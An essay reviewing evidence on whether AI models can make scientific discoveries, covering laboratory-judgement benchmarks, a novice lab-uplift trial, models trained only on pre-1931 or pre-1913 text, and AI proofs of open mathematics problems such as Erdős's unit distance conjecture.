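More recent tests use decisions that working scientists made. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared 96 published laboratory protocols with the versions that scientists had adapted for their own experiments, and turned the differences into 149 tasks. Nine models with web access had to propose suitable changes to the protocols. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2 per cent of the available credit, and the others earned between 34.1 and 47.1 per cent. The models did relatively well at drawing conclusions from evidence, and worse on tasks that required an expert's sense of which approach is best.

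Sivakumar and colleagues chose difficult tasks and did not measure how well human experts would score, so the 59.2 per cent figure does not directly measure the gap between models and people. One of the nine language models tested was also the grader.

Choosing the next experiment is closer to the judgement that Yudkowsky had in mind. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decision points from real records of drug discovery and genomics. They gave five AI agents the evidence available at the time, withheld what the laboratory did next, and marked the answers against 406 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at about 41 per cent. Across all five agents, the pass rate was 47 per cent on criteria about what something was and 21 per cent on criteria that required a choice or ranking. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment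 should come first.

The agents often had the necessary knowledge. On five decisions that every agent had got wrong, the researchers added one sentence directing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, and it then got all five right. In one case, four of the five agents had designed the experiment that would separate a cause from a side effect, but ranked it second. The added sentence said to put such an experiment first. A supervisor might give a student the same advice, which gives Yudkowsky's view some support, but the result also shows that a mentor's lesson can be short enough to write down.

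These results come from 20 tasks, with one run per agent, and the marking assumes that the laboratory chose correctly. Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, which sells data of this kind and so benefits if models appear to need it.

Models do better when the evidence is already in digital form. On Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), in which agents investigate biological data entirely by computer, the best model was right 81 per cent of the time in November 2026. On LifeSciBench, a test of research tasks written by experts, the best model passed 45.1 per cent of text-only tasks but 28.1 per cent of those that came with files or web links, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Announces Benchmarks for AI Life Sciences Research*. OpenAI counts a task as passed if the model earns at least 70 per cent of the marks.

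Outside biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of practical computer tasks, up from 65.7 per cent for the previous model. OSWorld 2.0 and the biology tests differ too much in difficulty for a direct comparison. Still, office work on a computer leaves far more digital traces than manual work, so models should inherit more of the knowledge behind it.

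### From good answers to work at the bench

People may not be able to use an AI model's answers even when the answers are good. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use leading AI models and the web, and 76 could use only the web. Everyone worked without human help for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks chosen to represent work with viruses, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

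Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps. In a combined analysis of all the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

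The trial is therefore better evidence against a huge benefit than against a modest one. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished in either group, a moderate difference would have been hard to detect.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, after statistical adjustment.

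There are several likely reasons the benefit was so much smaller at the bench. Whoever writes a test question has already picked out the relevant facts and used the right terms. A novice at the bench has to notice that something looks wrong, describe it to the model, and judge whether the reply makes sense. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Growing cells was the only task where the researchers checked whether the people who used the models most did better, and they did not.

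Bad advice was another cause of failure. The original analysis of one task counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, yet only 12 finished, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 had used the right materials in their final attempt, and only 29 of these had also used a suitable method. The success rate of the hands-on work may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent (12 in 29), rather than 21 per cent (12 in 56). Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people.

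Better advice can have only a small visible effect when the hands-on work remains difficult. Suppose it doubles the share of people who choose the right materials, from 40 to 80 per cent, but only 15 per cent of those people can do the manual part. The completion rate then rises from 6 to 12 per cent. In groups the size of those in the trial, about five people would finish without the better advice and nine with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

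Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. More than half of the web-only group succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without an in-person teacher. Video can evidently convey some know-how that text does not, and developers can train models on video too.

The trial measured how well beginners pick up know-how from a model, not how well a model inherits it from people. A model that directs skilled technicians or robots does not depend on a beginner's skill, but bad advice would still spoil its experiments.

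### Copying know-how or rediscovering it

Developers can fill part of the gap by asking experts to write down what they know. For *LabOPBench* (2026), 22 people with laboratory experience turned real laboratory material into 756 questions about practical decisions, mostly in chemistry. The questions are for testing, but experts can write training examples the same way. Such examples pass on existing know-how, but only the part that experts can put into words. *LabOPBench* also leaves out anything that depends on an unrecorded condition in one laboratory, because every question had to be answerable from the supplied evidence and relevant scientific knowledge.

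Scientists' existing notebooks also record know-how. *Notes2Skills* (2026) turns them into instructions for AI agents while preserving how certain the scientist was, so that an idea for a possible next step is not presented as an established method. It does not claim to recover expertise that the scientist never recorded.

Records of people at work can capture more than the people making them realise. A photograph of a working TEA laser would have shown the capacitor in its frame, whether or not the photographer knew why it was there. Similarly, the edited protocols behind *BenchBench-Protocol* show what a scientist changed without anyone having to ask for an explanation.

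Recording hands-on work is harder because people have to accept being watched. In interviews for *Beyond the Desk* (2026), scientists said they had taught themselves practical skills by trial and error and would like spoken, hands-free help from AI. An assistant with a camera could give that help and collect examples of skilled work, but some of the scientists were strongly averse to a system that would observe them and interrupt with suggestions.

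Sensor data can record a skilled person's movements for a robot to copy, or the robot's own attempts, which help it work out a method for itself. Similarly, when an AI agent tries something, sees it fail and corrects it, the record of its work contains know-how that the agent found, which may or may not match what people already knew.

Riddle (2026), in *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, reports on laboratories where AI-controlled robots take over the most laborious work. Such a laboratory can also rediscover know-how that nobody passed on, by varying conditions and recording the results, including failures. Each discovery still requires materials and time, and using robots does not make cells grow faster.

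Some know-how does not need to be inherited, because people have built it into a product. Collins lists ready-made equipment as one way difficult experiments become routine, and firms were selling TEA lasers within a few years of the 1970 announcement. A designer who buys one does not need to know about the wire. Someone building a new kind of laser might still need to, though a robot could find the right wire length in a few trials if whatever was directing it included that length among the things to vary.

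## Testing models trained only on old text

A language model that writes out the equations of general relativity has almost certainly read them, so its answer is not evidence that it could have discovered them. Researchers can remove this doubt by testing a *historical model*, a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. If the model arrives at a discovery that people made after that date, and its training data contains no later text, it must have added something to what it inherited.

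### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test in February 2026. He would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). He would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning it has human-level ability across a broad range of tasks. Hassabis has since repeated the proposal while predicting AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

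The cutoff date affects how much of a discovery is already in the training text. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. A model with a 1911 cutoff would start with some of the ideas behind general relativity, provided its training text included the German journals where Einstein published.

In a more formal version of the test, an expert committee chooses a breakthrough after developers have submitted their system. The committee collects only the knowledge that existed before the breakthrough. The testers then describe the problems that scientists of the time could not solve, taking care not to point to clues that look important only in hindsight. If the system asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, the testers supply the data. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical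 one, or better.

### Results so far

Experiments so far have been much more modest. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation, so that any difference between the two would come from the text.

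The twin did better on average. The two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks, but talkie-1930 scored lower on knowledge questions. Leaving out questions about things that did not exist in 1930 roughly halved that gap.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether historical models could learn to program. They gave historical and web-trained models short Python problems, with a few functions as examples. A problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was right. This is a generous standard, because a model with a 1 per cent chance on each attempt has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The historical models still did far worse than the web-trained ones, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct program they wrote was either one simple line or a small change to an example.

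One success involved a cipher that moves each letter five places along the alphabet. The prompt contained the encoding function, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues suggest that the model understood inverse functions. But a model that copied the encoding formula and flipped one of its three plus or minus signs at random would be right about a third of the time.

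In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They compared several historical models with two modern ones, GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-4B, on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

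| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions right | Harder questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The strongest historical model therefore did somewhat better than a small model from 2019, but much worse than a 2025 model with less than a third as many parameters. Modern wording and subjects account for some of the difference, but the historical models are clearly weak at school science.

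For the Machina Mirabilis project, Michael Hla trained GPT-1900 on text from before 1900 and prompted it with the evidence that led to relativity and quantum theory. GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder ARC questions. A sentence from such a model that resembles one of Planck's or Einstein's ideas is weak evidence of discovery unless the model can also derive the idea's consequences. A sister model, *GPT-1905*, has the same number of parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. Its training text covers Lorentz's electron theory but not special relativity, so comparing the two models could show whether a few more years of physics help a model arrive at a later idea.

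Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model at the level of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest historical models. Other projects use languages other than English. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on 3.1 billion words from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model.

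### Named and disguised episodes

Researchers can also look for signs of memory in a modern model by hiding what a problem is about. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports this test on an open model with 20 billion parameters. In each trial, the model saw two rival explanations and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing theory. For example, Lorentz kept the ether, the supposed medium for light, while Einstein gave the same equations a new meaning without it.

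The researchers used three episodes from the history of science and two they constructed, and ran 12 trials of each. In the disguised version, they renamed every quantity but kept the figures showing how well each explanation fitted the data. In another version, they also removed those figures.

| Episode | Named | Disguised | Disguised, no figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
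| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The disguise did not hide relativity, because its square-root formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. On the other four episodes, the model chose correctly in only 17 of 48 disguised trials, or about 35 per cent, while guessing would score 50 per cent. The researchers conclude only that, on these five episodes, the model behaved as if it was recalling rather than judging.

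The constructed episodes complicate this conclusion. The model scored 83 per cent on them when it could see the names, although it could not have read their outcomes in any history book. Replacing "dust" with "quantity B" also prevents a reader from using what they know about how dust affects light, which would make the task harder for a physicist too. The test shows that this model depended heavily on familiar words, but memory of how each dispute ended may explain only part of the drop.

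### Sources of error

Historical models avoid the need for disguises, but later facts can leak into their training text and produce a false success. These facts come from misdated documents, modern introductions to old books, and footnotes that later editors added. Levine and colleagues built a filter for such material, yet an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as US president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can state some facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. One modern preface to a physics textbook could spoil a test on relativity, though a stray fact about the United Nations would not.

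Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes from their text, but they accept that removing every leak of later text is difficult. To check the cutoffs, they measured the probabilities that models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Historical models predicted descriptions of events after their cutoffs less well, while a modern model performed about equally well across the period. The cutoffs therefore mostly work, though this check could easily miss a single leaked passage.

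Scanning errors, by contrast, make a model weaker than its sources should allow. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software has to convert images of printed pages into text. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on text from conventional scanning software achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer AI transcribers make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts, so using them risks creating leaks. Conventional software struggles with all but the simplest layouts, and it probably does worse than usual on pages full of equations.

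Old text is also scarce. The 2024 model that trained on 15 trillion tokens had about 58 times as much text as talkie-1930 and 278 times as much as TypewriterLM. Papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13 per cent of TypewriterLM's text, although the books that supply nearly all the rest include some science. Training went through this text about 2.6 times, so a result that appeared in only one paper came up two or three times, which is usually too few for a model to retain it.

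Training a historical model to answer questions is also difficult because there are no ready-made examples from the period. Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate talkie's answers and adjusted talkie towards those with high ratings. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in the style of a modern web list. A judge that knows modern physics could similarly reward answers that are closer to modern physics. Luo and colleagues reduced the risk by building TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely from words in passages written before 1913, though they used a modern model to write the first 1,000 instructions.

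The extra training can also hide what a model has learned. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. It scored some models by whether they gave a correct answer a higher probability than wrong ones. On questions of knowledge and inference, talkie-1930 was right 44.0 per cent of the time before the extra training and 25.1 per cent afterwards, while its web-trained twin scored 34.1 per cent. When models had to write their own answers, historical models did much worse than commercial ones. Asking a historical model to write out a theory may therefore underestimate the model, so researchers could also measure whether it gives the right theory a higher probability than plausible wrong ones.

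Prompts can give away part of the answer even when the training text contains nothing from after the discovery. Suppose physicists in 1900 knew 1,000 results that might have mattered, and a breakthrough came from combining three of them. There are about 166 million ways to choose three results from 1,000, so a prompt that lists the right three supplies about 27 bits of information. Einstein had to work out which results to combine, but the model is told by someone who already knows the discovery. Even a one-sentence hint made a large difference in the drug-discovery and genomics test described earlier.

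### Zahavy's argument

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that language models lack an ability that the Einstein test requires. Zahavy starts from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as a cycle where a scientist jumps from experience to a set of axioms, deduces consequences from them, and checks those consequences against experience. Zahavy relates this cycle to three kinds of inference. *Deduction* applies a rule to a case, *induction* draws a general rule from many cases, and *abduction* invents an explanation for a surprising result.

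Zahavy then argues by elimination that Einstein reached general relativity through abduction, by imagining physical situations. Induction cannot explain the discovery, because physicists had almost no data that called for the theory. The only known failure of Newton's theory of gravity was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Deduction cannot explain it either, because deduction has to start from axioms, which physicists lacked. Zahavy grants that a language model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions, but considers such models "structurally incapable" of reaching the assumptions themselves. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes giving AI systems a physically consistent simulation of the world.

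Zahavy argues persuasively that a program that only looked for patterns in measurements from before 1915 would have had little reason to replace Newton's theory. But Einstein also worked from published requirements that a new theory had to meet. It had to fit special relativity, agree with Newton's theory where gravity is weak, and explain why all bodies fall at the same rate, which experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion. Each requirement ruled out many possible theories.

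The claim about axioms is weaker. Nobody can deduce an axiom from nothing, but a searcher can propose one, work out its consequences, reject it if they contradict known facts, and try again. Finding an axiom is then a search, and its difficulty depends on how many candidates remain. Einstein's seven years of work on general relativity look more like a search than a single leap. Language models already make small abductive inferences. When a model guesses which faulty line explains a program's strange output, it infers a cause from a surprising result. Zahavy therefore needs to explain why a system that can guess a hidden bug could never guess a new axiom. The main reason offered is that language models lack Einstein's grounding in physical sensation.

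The history of particle physics casts doubt on that reason. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reviews eight cases in which physicists added a concept to the Standard Model, the accepted theory of fundamental particles. In four of them, a mathematical argument came first and the experiment followed years or decades later. For example, physicists proposed the charm quark to cancel out certain unwanted processes in the theory. Nobody has a bodily sense of how quarks behave, so requiring a theory to be consistent can sometimes lead to a new concept without help from bodily experience.

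*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more cautious version of Zahavy's conclusion. They divide discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They give examples of AI systems finding solutions and equations, but put a question mark in place of an example of a new framework. They attribute this pattern to human incentives and practical choices, because many of the most visible systems aim at accurate prediction rather than explanation. If they are right, developers might close the gap by training systems for other goals. The AI proofs of famous conjectures later in 2026 do not settle the dispute, because those proofs start from accepted axioms.

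### From small historical models to large modern ones

A small historical model that fails the Einstein test does little to support Zahavy, because most people who disagree with Zahavy would also expect it to fail. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that large models can make such discoveries. If they can, a 13-billion-parameter historical model might succeed in only 3 of 100 tests. If they cannot, luck or leaked text might produce an apparent success in 1 of 1,000 tests. A failure then lowers the probability that large models can make such discoveries from 50 to about 49 per cent, while a success raises it to about 97 per cent. If leaks instead produce false successes in 2 of 100 tests, a success raises it to only 60 per cent.

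The largest modern models have many times more parameters than talkie-1930 and far more training text. Reinforcement learning has also trained them to work through long problems in writing before answering. A historical model of the same size would run short of training text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, a small fraction of 15 trillion tokens, and a 1911 cutoff would leave less. It is fairer to compare talkie-1930 with its web-trained twin. If the twin also fails on equally hard problems that people solved after its own training text ended, the likely cause is the size of the models rather than the age of the text.

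General relativity is also an odd standard for comparing machines with human designers, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. Levine and colleagues suggest more modest targets, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers. Patents would supply thousands of cases instead of one, and researchers could compare a model's success rate with that of engineers of the time.

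Large models need a different test, because their training text already describes all these inventions. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses invented physical worlds, where recalling real physics is not enough. Researchers can also give a large model an unsolved problem, since no training text contains the solution.

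## New results from today's models

Unsolved problems are the cleanest test for a large model, but until recently language models had solved almost none. In early 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why systems that had memorised nearly everything people know had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much medicine would notice two facts that together pointed to a cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) prints his question with a reply from the economist Tyler Cowen. In 2023 Cowen had joked that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked for them, but by 2025 he was less sure.

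In *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, blamed the way models learn. He had found school easy and research hard, because research meant doubting what the books said. He argued that language models were the same kind of good student. They filled gaps between things people already knew, whereas Copernicus went against almost everything astronomers of his time believed. Wolf expected a model to produce an elegant proof soon, but he would count a result as a breakthrough in mathematics only if it linked unrelated fields and opened a new area of research.

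### Discoveries hidden in the published record

The connections Patel had in mind exist. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson showed that published articles can together imply a result that none of them states. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) describes a pattern in which one group of articles shows that A affects B and another shows that B affects C. Nobody has asked whether A affects C, because the two groups never cite each other and no other article cites them together.

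Swanson's first case was Raynaud's disease, in which cold sharply reduces blood flow to the fingers and toes. Research on diet had found that fish oil can make blood less viscous, and separate research had found abnormally viscous blood in Raynaud's patients. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help them. Two years later, medical researchers reported the first clinical trial in which it did. Swanson also linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven indirect connections, and more than a dozen research groups later reported supporting evidence.

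Swanson and Smalheiser offered these inferences only as hypotheses. Fish oil, for instance, might have thinned the blood too little to matter. Their program, Arrowsmith, listed the words that appeared in the titles of both sets of articles, but a person who knew the subject decided which words pointed to a real link. Swanson and Smalheiser described seven cases in ten years.

The number of possible links between specialties grows much faster than the literature. A thousand specialties form 499,500 pairs, and two thousand form almost two million, so each specialist sees a shrinking share of them. A model's breadth should suit it well to Swanson's method, which is why the lack of discoveries was so puzzling.

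### Old answers to open problems

Mathematicians could conveniently test the models on problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He left thousands of precise questions, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester has collected more than 1,200 of them on a website. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that its model had solved ten of the open problems. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), Bloom pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions already in print.

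An old result is easy to mistake for a new one. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price announced an AI solution to problem 333 on Christmas morning. Within hours, someone noticed that Erdős had solved it himself in 1977. In January 2026 they used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. They had learned that the model made little progress when told a problem was unsolved, so they worded their requests to make the problem sound easier. Cowen's joke was therefore partly true, because the results depended on how people asked.

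Finding a forgotten proof is *retrieval*, which returns a lost solution to the stock of usable knowledge but adds nothing new. A Google DeepMind team ran Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open, and reported in January that the model had solved four and found old solutions to nine more. In May a second DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. If every attempt cost $300, each solution cost nearly $12,000, counting the failures.

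### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced a much bigger result, on a problem Erdős posed in 1946: how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. By choosing the scale of the grid carefully, Erdős got about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

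An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014, according to OpenAI (2026).

Erdős's construction treats each grid point as a *Gaussian integer*, a complex number a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers. It uses whole numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes these distances 1. Multiplying 65, which is 5 × 13, by another suitable prime, 17, gives 1,105 and doubles the number of neighbours to 32. Erdős kept the number system fixed and used more and more primes.

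The model's proof keeps the primes fixed and changes the number system. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version, which replaces the Gaussian integers with a sequence of ever larger number systems. Each system forms a lattice, or regular grid, in a space with f coordinates, where each coordinate is a point on a plane. The proof shows that many steps between lattice points have length exactly 1 in every coordinate. Keeping only one coordinate of each lattice point gives points on an ordinary plane, and any two points connected by such a step are still one unit apart.

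As f grows, the number of points and the number of steps from each point both grow exponentially. Suppose each extra coordinate multiplied the points by 1,000 and the steps by 2. There would be n = 1,000^f points with about 2^f neighbours each. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, the number of neighbouring pairs would grow like n^1.1. In most sequences of number systems, the lattice also becomes sparser as f grows, which cancels the gain. Theorems by Golod and Shafarevich provide sequences in which this does not happen.

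The proof needed surprisingly little from recent research. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. That version is 14,831 lines long and assumes only two earlier results without proving them, one by Golod and Shafarevich and one by Shafarevich alone. Mathematicians had already used the same sequences of number systems to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. Those problems involve many dimensions, so a high-dimensional lattice is an obvious tool to try. The new idea was to let the number systems grow without limit in a problem about a flat plane.

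Sawin explains why people had missed it. Anyone who tries to generalise Erdős's grid will probably pick one larger number system and add primes, as Erdős did. Every choice of system gives exactly Erdős's old result, so nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample with systems of limited size and failed. Tim Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but never about disproving it. But most of the ideas in the model's written reasoning were attempts at a counterexample.

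OpenAI gave a general-purpose model a collection of Erdős problems, and the model produced the proof in one go, without people steering the search. People then used Codex, an OpenAI tool, to improve the write-up. Outside mathematicians simplified the argument, and within weeks a group including Bloom disproved a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. People did almost all the work on that result, according to the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), although the model's proof directly inspired it.

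Melanie Matchett Wood, who wrote one of the comments that Alon and colleagues collected, believes the same experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the proof. But before the proof existed, nobody had a reason to bring them together or to think they should look for a counterexample. The model had the breadth of such a team and could spend time on an unpopular idea. Wood also warns that one success does not show how often AI systems have offered wrong proofs.

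### A new code for an old problem

On 1 August OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematics problems. Nobody had made progress on the main result of any of them for at least ten years. Willison (2026) reports that each solution cost less than $2,000, but notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried and failed to solve other major problems.

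In October OpenAI released several hundred more papers. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed more than twenty years earlier. It concerns equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, such as x − y = 3, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. If all the equations can hold at once, they are easy to solve, because you can choose any value for one unknown and work out the others from it. According to the conjecture, if only 99 per cent can hold at once, finding values that satisfy even 1 per cent is NP-hard, provided the clock has enough hours. This means that a fast method for finding such values would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

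Such hardness proofs rely on error-correcting codes, which store information with enough redundancy to reveal mistakes. Researchers had tried and failed to prove the conjecture with two existing codes, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code. The AI proof introduces a new one. Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture since about 2009, calls it "Hadamard with a noise test" in a lecture abstract reproduced in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026). She considers the code the proof's main innovation. She also points out smaller tricks that may be useful elsewhere, including a quadratic formula that behaves like a linear one.

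OpenAI supplied a Lean version and a write-up that Moshkovitz found hard to read. She spent weeks working through the write-up with Khot and other specialists, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. People therefore supplied the question, the codes that did not work and much of the explanation, and the model produced the working code.

Aaronson also describes two AI results on the limits of computing. An OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, needs exponential time, by finding an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). The startup Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model and its own software to prove a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The proof rules out one kind of quantum speed-up. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture themselves,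 given some more years.

### Old material in physics and history

In physics, people have more often worked with the models. In February Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) described a result about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Physicists had worked out by hand how small numbers of gluons interact in a special case where most researchers had assumed the answer was zero. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their long expressions, spotted a pattern and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model then derived the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. The physicists had known to examine this case partly because of earlier work by others.

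How much help a model received matters when people count its discoveries. Anthropic also covers First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had kept unpublished. OpenAI claimed six correct answers, but the prompt for one problem recommended a particular proof technique. As with historical models, a hint like that supplies part of the solution.

The physicist Matt Schwartz used Claude in a way that closely resembles Swanson's method. Claude first helped him solve whole classes of integrals that particle physicists need. Schwartz then used AI to find other sciences where the same integrals appear, and worked with specialists in those fields on dozens of projects. Matt Strassler, who reports this in a post on Planet Musings (2026), thinks it would have been impossible before mid-2026.

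Historians have found links of the same kind in archives. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), the historian Benjamin Breen describes how GPT-6 Astra decoded a German Enigma message from July 1941 that earlier attempts had failed to break. The decisive step seems to have been spotting a note on a specialist website about related messages in a German archive, some of them uncoded. Breen also used Astra to identify the French alchemical text behind a Latin passage by Isaac Newton, apparently for the first time.

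The historian Mark Humphries had wondered since 2022 who drew Yale University's album of Canadian scenes from 1808. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) reports that the model suggested a French aristocrat, the Viscount of Chabot, because a fur trader's diary recorded him leaving Montreal at the right time. The model also found a 2014 doctoral thesis with a footnote mentioning Chabot's own travel diary. Humphries ordered copies of that diary from the archives. The handwriting matched the album's captions, and in one entry Chabot described sketching a fort from the viewpoint shown in the album. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also named Chabot but did not find his diary, so its answer would have been much harder to confirm.

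### Combination or new concept

Finding Erdős's 1977 solution was clearly retrieval. Naming Chabot was combination, since it put separate records together to reach a conclusion that none of them contained. The unit distance proof is harder to classify. Arul Shankar, another mathematician who commented on it, credits the model with original and ingenious ideas. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make Einstein-style breakthroughs, reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan calls the proof a real conceptual advance because the model introduced small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. He adds that it still combined ideas from existing mathematics.

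The new code in the Unique Games proof is stronger evidence of a new concept, because experts had needed such a code and lacked one. Yet its nickname describes an old code with an added test. Human inventions such as the ship's rudder also combine old and new elements. Whether something counts as a new concept or a clever combination depends partly on how finely one divides it into parts.

Gowers suggests a measure that avoids this problem. It uses k, the length in bits of the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof. An expert without the hints could try every possible list, so the difficulty is roughly 2^k plus the time needed to finish the proof. Ten bits of hints mean about a thousand lists to try, and 30 bits mean about a billion. A machine that can make a thousand times as many attempts as a person therefore gains only about ten bits.

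Gowers thinks a few hints would have taken an expert most of the way to the unit distance proof. The hints are to look for a counterexample, generalise the standard grid, and try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the proof of a related Erdős conjecture, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz found without AI, would need a much longer list of hints. Gowers says this is speculation, and nobody has estimated how many hints the Unique Games proof would need. In May, Gowers also expected AI to soon solve problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

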